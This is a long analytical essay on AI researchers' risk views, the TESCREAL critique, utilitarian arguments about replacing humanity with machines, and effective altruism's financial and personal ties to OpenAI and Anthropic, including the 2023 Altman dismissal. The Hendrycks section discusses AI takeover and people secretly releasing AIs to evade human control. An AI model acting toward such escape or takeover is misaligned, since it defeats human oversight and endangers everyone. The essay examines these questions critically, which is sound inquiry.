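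*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, found much less fear of extinction. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Another 4% named the alignment or control of AI, 2% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1% human disempowerment. An answer could count under more than one heading, so at most about one researcher in ten named any of these last four concerns.

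The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may worry more about harms that are already happening. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while fewer than half were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

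Each team chose a question that suited its own interests. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could foresee it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked every respondent about outcomes like extinction in two different ways and got similar answers. This is a good defence of the wording, but it doesn't show that researchers can forecast such things. The researchers' forecasts about timing varied by decades depending on the wording. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds only by 2098.

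The London team's question has the opposite weakness. It lets researchers name only one main worry, so it can't show how many take extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% figure to counter talk of extinction, and conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. The answers support only the narrower conclusion that extinction is rarely researchers' main worry.

Researchers come closest to agreement in their optimism about AI. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Less than 1% thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. However, O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high benefits and high risks.

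Despite their optimism, they disagree about policy. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A much smaller poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found a similar mixture. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, while 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. That poll is too small to show whether researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

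Most of these researchers work in universities. In the London survey, 77% worked for universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included both government and company staff. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents employees of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find people. Studies of specialists have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, and only nine of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could be conscious, recommends that future studies question the people developing frontier systems.

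It is hard to guess how the missing answers would change the results. Someone who fears AI may refuse to work for a company that builds it, or may join one to make it safer. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry, but "industry" includes many firms that only use AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help prepare for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This shows that the concern exists inside the companies, but because the signatories chose themselves, it doesn't show how many of their colleagues share it.

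### The TESCREAL thesis

A critic could accept all these surveys and still say that a single ideology drives the industry, because a few leaders set its goals. Gebru and Torres made the best-known argument of this kind in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual task, when nobody has shown that the world needs one. They trace the goal to seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL:

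- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind
- extropianism, an early transhumanist movement with a strong libertarian streak
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to surpass people and transform the world, perhaps soon
- cosmism, in a modern form that hopes people will merge with machines and spread through space
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

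Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. On this view, transhumanists share the eugenicists' goal of producing better people but want to use engineering instead of breeding.

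The movements also share people. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, before he wrote the papers that longtermism is based on. Yudkowsky argued with extropians on their mailing list and set up an institute to build superintelligent AI, then decided that such AI was too dangerous and founded LessWrong. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, a modern cosmist, who popularised it.

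Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI shares the goal of a future in which AGI brings abundance and people or their successors live much longer and settle space. They say believers in this future can treat present harms as minor and worth accepting to reach it. They also say that eugenicist attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in the movement. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres therefore use "ideology" in both the everyday and the critical sense.

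The most common objection is that TESCREAL groups bitter enemies together. Yudkowsky wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen calls the idea of existential risk an enemy of progress. Torres replies in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" have common origins. Torres says both sides want much the same future but disagree about how dangerous it is to build the AI that would bring it about.

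That is a fair description of many people on both sides. Each side could use an argument from Bostrom's paper on the cost of delay. But if the same ideology can lead one person to support a ban on superintelligence and another to call regulation murder, knowing that someone holds it doesn't help predict which policies they support. It may help predict what they think is important. People from these movements usually believe that AGI is possible and that nothing else matters as much, and this belief can attract money and talent to AGI whether they want to speed it up or slow it down.

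Another objection is that Gebru and Torres judge ideas by their origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Sociologists now use those methods to measure racial discrimination, and few people would call the results eugenicist. An idea's origins can show critics where to look for prejudice, but critics still have to find it in what people now believe or do.

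In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the extropians' mailing list, for which he apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although he expected genetic engineering to overtake any such trend. This is good evidence about Bostrom's views but weak evidence about those of an engineer at OpenAI. Effective altruists' largest donations also count against the charge of eugenics. Someone who buys bednets for children in Africa because every life counts equally is acting against the central belief of eugenics. Torres could answer that longtermists rank those children below people who don't exist yet, which is a serious criticism of longtermism but a different one from eugenics.

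Globaia, which made a guide to the paper, notes that Gebru and Torres's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know of any connection to those ideologies. Surveys of researchers therefore can't refute the thesis. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of 475 members of an AI research society put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Gebru and Torres could say that this supports their thesis, since the companies pursue AGI anyway.

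Some people outside the TESCREAL movements also want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who came from a Chinese hedge fund and founded DeepSeek, says this is his goal. Commercial gain, national rivalry and scientific curiosity can all lead people to it, and Google and Meta had reasons to build general-purpose models that had nothing to do with settling space. The TESCREAL movements probably made AGI a respectable ambition earlier than it would otherwise have been, but it is much harder to show that the race would stop without them.

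Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge or a medical scanner because its designers have specified what it should do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly for safety. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Amodei's proposal to test models for four particular dangers is a partial answer, because a tester can specify what counts as helping someone make a biological weapon. But a model that passed those tests could still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

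### The Economist's fear of a confident few

The Economist's October 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times republished, is much friendlier to effective altruism. It calls the movement admirable and says the charge that its members are cultish fanatics is too crude. But it criticises effective altruists for turning ethics into a problem of optimisation, and argues that people who add up the interests of billions can lose sight of each person's dignity. Lenin thought that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood workers' interests better than the workers did. Someone who claims to act for trillions of future people could justify almost anything in the same way.

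In a 2022 interview, before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning to an extreme. The economist Tyler Cowen described a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to take it and keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected total is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. Someone who cares only about the expected total should keep playing, even though this will almost certainly destroy everything.

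Few effective altruists would accept that bet, and MacAskill and Pummer's definition of the movement rules out violating moral constraints for the sake of a better overall outcome. The Economist fears that effective altruists will gain great power by controlling AI, though it doesn't expect atrocities. It says that many of those in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it, and compares them to the misaligned machines they worry about, which would pursue a single, fatally wrong objective.

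The Economist's editorial gives no figures for how many effective altruists think this way, and none of the surveys covered the question. Anthropic's founding argument is similar but rests on a weaker claim, that someone will build advanced AI anyway and careful people should be among those who do. Amodei has since called for outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Someone who trusted only his own company would not want that, unless he expected the testers to share his outlook. People outside effective altruism have shown the same confidence. Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google with AI, and founded xAI after he stopped trusting OpenAI. The Economist's warning is strongest as an argument against letting any small group control AI without outside checks.

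### Would utilitarians let humanity die out?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians, and that utilitarians might accept human extinction if it led to a universe full of happy machines. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of AI's dangers, and has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

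Hendrycks means total utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, meaning pleasure minus suffering. It counts every being's wellbeing equally, whatever its species. If conscious machines could get a thousand times as much happiness from a unit of energy as people can, a total utilitarian would want to give the machines all the energy. Philosophers have long used a creature like this, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, and Hendrycks thinks that AI could make it real.

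A utilitarian could favor giving energy to machines without being sure that they are conscious. If there is a 1% chance that they are, each unit of energy they receive produces 10 units of happiness in expectation, ten times what people would get from it. But if conscious machines were as likely to suffer as to be happy, the expected value would be zero.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered machines of this kind in their paper "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". As Hendrycks describes it, they suggest a compromise in which the machines get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares this to keeping humanity in a terrarium. By Bostrom's earlier estimate of ten trillion stars, humans would still get a billion. A utilitarian who accepted the compromise would give up only a ten-thousandth of the total in exchange for humanity's survival.

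Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a division. If voters decided to keep AI permanently under human control, some utilitarians might think this would prevent an enormous amount of machine happiness. They might secretly release AIs that shared their values, accepting some risk that humanity would die out. Hendrycks also notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished existential risk from the risk of human extinction. If happy machines replaced humanity, that would be human extinction but, in this usage, hardly an existential catastrophe.

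One effective altruist recommended the essay to others in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, and said that the movement must be ready to answer it. Several members replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's happiness. A utilitarian therefore has as much reason as anyone else to prevent such an AI from taking over. This is a good answer for most of the scenarios that effective altruists fear, but not for Hendrycks's hardest case, in which a utilitarian believes that the AI has the right values.

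Another member objected that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads, although impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", a theory on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. That member distrusted this alternative, as did a critic who noted that one table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Common sense supports neither that weighting nor replacing humanity.

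Effective altruists tend to count animals' interests. A quarter of the respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were vegan, a far higher share than in the general population. This supports Hendrycks's premise that many of them don't favour their own species, but not favouring humans is very different from accepting human extinction. His only numbers on that come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, and no survey has tested them.

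The most direct statements Hendrycks quotes come from people outside effective altruism. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has said that human extinction would be acceptable if humanity were holding the universe back. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Musk that digital life was the natural next step. Hendrycks classes such people as accelerationists. From the utilitarian side, he quotes Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

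Hendrycks's evidence for utilitarians inside the companies is mostly personal ties to the movement, such as marriages and a shared house. He concedes that it may be that none of the people he names endorse human extinction. He still wants the government to treat utilitarian influence at AI companies as an "insider threat" and to block it once AI can do more of the research. That would make a person's moral philosophy grounds for official suspicion because of what it might lead them to do. A rule against secretly releasing an AI or evading human control would address the danger he describes, and it would apply equally to accelerationists, utilitarians and people who just want to get rich.

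## How closely are effective altruists tied to the AI companies?

The personal ties that Hendrycks cites are real, and company announcements, court filings and a share prospectus document many more. Most of these ties are to Anthropic. But to prove influence, a critic also has to find a decision that would have gone differently without such a tie.

### What each kind of tie can prove

| Kind of tie | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
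|---|---|---|
| Stated membership | Someone accepted the movement's ideas, or some of them, on a certain date | Whether they still do, and whether it affects their work |
| Money | Who paid whom, how much, and what rights came with the payment | Whether anyone used those rights |
| Past jobs | Someone knows the movement's people and methods from the inside | Whether they took its views with them when they left |
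| Family and friendship | Easy access, and sometimes a shared financial interest | Whether the two people agree |
| Shared belief | Two people would often make the same choice | Whether either got the belief from the other |

Financial ties are the easiest to check, because investors and grantmakers sign contracts, which may give them a vote or a board seat. Membership is the hardest to check. EA has no leader, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to Khaleej Times. The closest thing to a membership roll is Giving What We Can's list of people who have pledged to donate 10% of their income, which can include people who don't care about AI and omit people who have spent years in the movement.

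### OpenAI's $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Good Ventures gave the money over three years, according to a profile of its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on Newsio. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were responsible for overseeing its safety and governance work.

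Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work its grant would fund. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Google already owned DeepMind, so a charity had little chance of a board seat there. Open Philanthropy also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks.

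Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. But OpenAI had published material closer to that view before Karnofsky joined the board, so his seat can't have caused the change. Open Philanthropy now described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

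Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI, which received the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI too. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, but it didn't name the advisers.

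Open Philanthropy's personal ties to OpenAI were a serious conflict of interest, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them. They don't prove that friendship caused the grant. By Open Philanthropy's account, OpenAI first approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger plan. A grantmaker with the same fears about AI and no friends at OpenAI might well have done the same.

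Influence may also have run the other way. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the company must have wanted something else, the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy had already addressed part of this argument, saying it was comfortable making such a large grant partly because OpenAI had plenty of other income and wouldn't become dependent on it. But that also supports Hoffman's point, since a recipient that doesn't depend on a donor has less reason to do what the donor wants. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, 33 times the size of the grant.

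Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders still have little evidence about this. On the movement's online forum, one member recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them. Her claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

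Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman in 2023. Some of OpenAI's staff still come from effective altruism, especially those who work on safety, but the company lost many of its ties to the movement when Anthropic's founders left. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a 2023 Vox profile of Anthropic, notes that all seven founders had worked at OpenAI.

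### Who paid for Anthropic

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on existential risk, led the round. Other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a foundation now called Polaris Ventures), and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who doesn't belong to the effective altruism movement.

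The round valued Anthropic at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), so the round's investors together bought at most about a fifth of the company. Tallinn's share isn't public, but he told the Estonian newspaper's investment site that several later rounds had diluted it heavily.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its next round, in 2022, and said that Sam Bankman-Fried had led it. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested $500 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. If all of that went into the 2022 round, FTX supplied 86% of it and about 70% of the total from Anthropic's first two rounds.

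FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold its stake, by then about 7.8% of Anthropic, to repay customers. They sold most of it for $884 million in early 2024. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that an investment company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi bought the most, for nearly $500 million, and that the other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. The administrators sold the remaining 15 million shares a few months later for $452 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The sales brought in about 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and none of the money went to effective altruist causes.

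People close to EA provided most of the money that got Anthropic started. Training large models was already expensive, and without that money a company of 40 people would have grown more slowly or needed other backers. The funding is weaker evidence that investors told Anthropic what to do, since FTX's shares reportedly carried no votes and Bankman-Fried's influence ended when FTX collapsed. By late 2023 Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion between them, more than eight times what Anthropic's first two funding rounds had raised.

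Most of the money now flows from the AI companies towards effective altruism. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and some of that could go to causes that effective altruists favour. But giving shares to charity doesn't necessarily transfer the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the prospectus that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. At the initial price of $83 a share, they were worth about $384 million.

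### The people at Anthropic

Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, when he was a student. He was the 43rd person to sign, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). That year he also publicly described donating $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. The pledge then covered only poverty in developing countries, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). In 2014 Giving What We Can changed the wording to improving the lives of others, so that members could also count gifts to animal welfare or the reduction of catastrophic risks. Amodei's signature is therefore good evidence that he took Peter Singer's argument about poverty seriously, but it doesn't show what he thought about AI.

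His co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also signed, as has Amanda Askell, who wrote principles for how Claude should behave. A Wall Street Journal analysis that Infobae cites found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees on the list. The Financial Times had counted more than 60 in August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Both numbers include former employees, so the share of current staff who have signed can't be calculated from them.

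Four of Anthropic's first 40 or so employees (Amodei, Brown, Clark and Askell) have signed the pledge, and only about 11,500 people worldwide have signed it. A random group of 40 people would be very unlikely to include four signatories. EA was clearly part of the social world from which Anthropic recruited, although some of the four may have signed later.

Signing the pledge is weak evidence of a person's views on building AI. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and the company's chief executive both signed it. Bankman-Fried also signed, as member 1,888, and lost his membership after his conviction.

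The clearest statement of membership in effective altruism comes from Ben Mann, who published a post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" in 2019. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Mann a co-founder of Anthropic, although he isn't one of the seven founders in its prospectus. The post is more direct evidence of his views than his friends or donations would be, but he wrote it two years before the company existed, and it only establishes what he thought then.

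Transformer also has the best comparison between companies. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The four also employ far more people than Anthropic, so the difference per employee is even larger.

There are reasons not to read too much into this number. Three of the 30 were recruiters, who may have come to hire rather than out of conviction. DeepMind is based in London, where the movement also holds conferences, so its effective altruists had less reason to fly to California. Transformer discloses that it is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, though a publication that wanted to protect the movement probably wouldn't have looked for this number.

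Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Amodei met as doctoral students, before the company existed. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts Kaplan's story of sharing a car with Amodei to an event and discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. That question is almost a definition of effective altruism. But two graduate students can discuss it without joining the movement, and they may have become friends because they already thought alike.

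Karnofsky is the most important link because he co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and has worked for the company since January 2025. Anthropic didn't announce his appointment, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) after he updated his LinkedIn page. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will use as its models become more dangerous, and he led the development of the version published in February 2026.

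Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders, is writing rules for Anthropic, a leading AI company, which is much stronger evidence of influence than signing a pledge or attending a conference. But he also has a large financial interest in the company's success. The disclosed holding of his wife, Daniela Amodei, which includes options and stock units that belong to him, came to about 241 million shares before Anthropic went public, worth about $20 billion at $83 each. Even if the couple give most of that away, his remaining interest could pull him away from what other effective altruists want as easily as his past could pull Anthropic towards it. He has said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, and that the policies he advocates would mostly lower the value of his family's shares.

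### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

DeepMind's early backers came from circles near EA rather than from the movement itself. Tallinn, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel put money into the company before Google bought it in 2014. In 2010, before EA had its name, DeepMind's founders had approached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute organised. The purchase ended the investors' stakes, and Google has not needed philanthropists' money since. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers write on EA's online forum, but the only count comparing its staff with other companies' is the small one from the San Francisco conference.

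Musk, who founded xAI, has several ties to effective altruism. He spoke at an EA conference and wrote in 2022 that William MacAskill's book on longtermism was a close match for his own philosophy. According to The Standard, MacAskill also put Musk in touch with Bankman-Fried. Hendrycks has advised xAI. Yet hardly anyone calls xAI an effective altruist company, and Musk's politics explain far more about Grok than MacAskill's book does.

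Meta has the biggest financial connection to effective altruism of any AI company, because Moskovitz's Facebook shares are the main source of the money that Good Ventures gives away. Yet neither Meta nor the effective altruists control the other, so a flow of money is not enough to show that one organisation controls another.

### Anthropic's denials

Daniela Amodei has distanced herself from effective altruism more than her brother, who says he is not part of it. In a 2025 interview with Wired, she said she wasn't an expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the same magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

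In a widely read post on EA's forum, one writer called this misleading. The writer did not object to Anthropic's leaders leaving the movement or never joining it, but thought it dishonest to suggest there was no strong connection. The writer listed many of the ties above and added that the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board then included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that Askell had once been married to MacAskill. Others pointed out that Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky had written on their 2017 wedding website that both were excited about effective altruism.

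The best reply in the discussion argued that people may lose interest in belonging to a community but still want to do good. The pledges of Amodei and Askell were more than ten years old, the movement had changed greatly since, and other early signatories had also drifted away. On this view, Daniela Amodei meant that the label no longer described her, and Askell meant that Anthropic is a company rather than an EA organisation. Both are reasonable things to tell a journalist. The reply also noted that the dispute concerned 44 words in an article that had just described the early investors' links to EA.

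The reply successfully defends what the two women said about their own identity, which outsiders are in no position to correct, but it is less convincing on the rest. "Outdated" is an odd description of a movement that was still holding conferences and to which Karnofsky had devoted most of his career. Askell's remark, taken alone, also suggests that Anthropic has a few effective altruists by chance, as any large technology company would, and the conference figures make that hard to believe.

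An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA described the company more accurately in the same discussion, as "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. The employee observed that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists. Because Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the movement's name, Anthropic has an obvious motive to play down its ties to EA, and its critics have a motive to exaggerate them. A short answer in one interview is weak evidence that the company has a policy of concealing the connection.

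### Lines on a map

In September 2026 DataRepublican, the online name of a conservative activist who traces the funding of non-profit groups, announced a map of the EA network. Coxon's resignation post had just drawn wide attention. Right-wing commentators were asking whether it was part of an organised campaign, and several had started looking into who funded groups such as METR, which tests AI models.

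DataRepublican explained the reasoning behind the map in a post the night before the map's release. The post starts with the objection, which The Economist also raised, that effective altruists let even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else. DataRepublican infers that they will accept almost any means of preventing extinction, including centralised world authority. When critics object that the same people finance AI companies and the groups that check them, DataRepublican answers that effective altruists want this arrangement.

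The objection is fair against some longtermist arguments. But most effective altruists who worry about AI think the chance of catastrophe is large, so they don't need the argument that DataRepublican attributes to them. Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with DataRepublican's theory, because a movement determined to stop AI at any cost would be unlikely to build one of the most capable AI models in the world. DataRepublican can reply that the movement's aim is control, but then warning about AI and building it both count as proof of the plan, and it is hard to think of anything members could do that would count against it.

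A more general weakness of these maps is that they draw the same line for a $30 million grant with a board seat, a job someone left in 2015, and an account on a web forum. If a map connects everyone who attended the same 1,000-person conference, it adds 499,500 lines, nearly all of them between people who never spoke. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* uses ties this weak, including a forum account opened in 2015, in its argument that effective altruists coordinated the campaign for a slowdown.

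A dense map of links to EA means little without a comparison. A similar map of Stanford graduates or former Google employees would also show them throughout the AI industry and among its critics. Finding four pledge signatories among 40 employees is informative because we know how rare signatories are elsewhere. The map has no such baseline, since the person who drew it only looked for links to EA.

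People who are closely connected can also be opponents. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer. The accusation may be wrong, but members of a coordinated campaign don't behave this way. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, yet Transformer published the article that set out Anthropic's ties in detail.

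An investigator can still use a map of these ties to decide where to look for conflicts of interest. Showing that one party directed another would take evidence such as an instruction, a condition attached to a grant, or a decision that someone reversed after a funder complained. Control goes further and requires a legal or practical power to overrule the people in charge. A board seat carries part of that power, because directors can vote to dismiss a chief executive.

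## Have effective altruists controlled how AI companies are run?

In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism. Two of the four had close ties to the movement. Anthropic has given a trust the power to choose most of its directors, and most of the first trustees came from effective altruist circles. If effective altruists have ever controlled an AI company, it was probably one of these two.

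### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose profits it capped. The non-profit's board controlled both. Its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

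The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year and the others did not replace them, which reduced a majority from five votes to four. The six who remained were Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair.

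The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned the same day. The directors made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. After she sided with Altman, they replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat.

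The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. Employees also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. The directors never explained publicly what Altman had been less than candid about, which gave employees and investors little reason to support them.

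### Was effective altruism the reason?

Within days of Sam Altman's firing, the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed the directors' devotion to effective altruism. Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement are well documented. Toner had worked at GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the Georgetown centre that employed her. McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo's ties are much thinner than critics often suggest. He knew Dustin Moskovitz from Facebook's early days and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but these were business connections. Sutskever worried about advanced AI but wasn't part of the movement.

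The dismissal would have failed without Toner and McCauley, but it also depended on both D'Angelo and Sutskever, so the effective altruists could not have done it alone.

Sutskever also did the most to start the effort to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission, he said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

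On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

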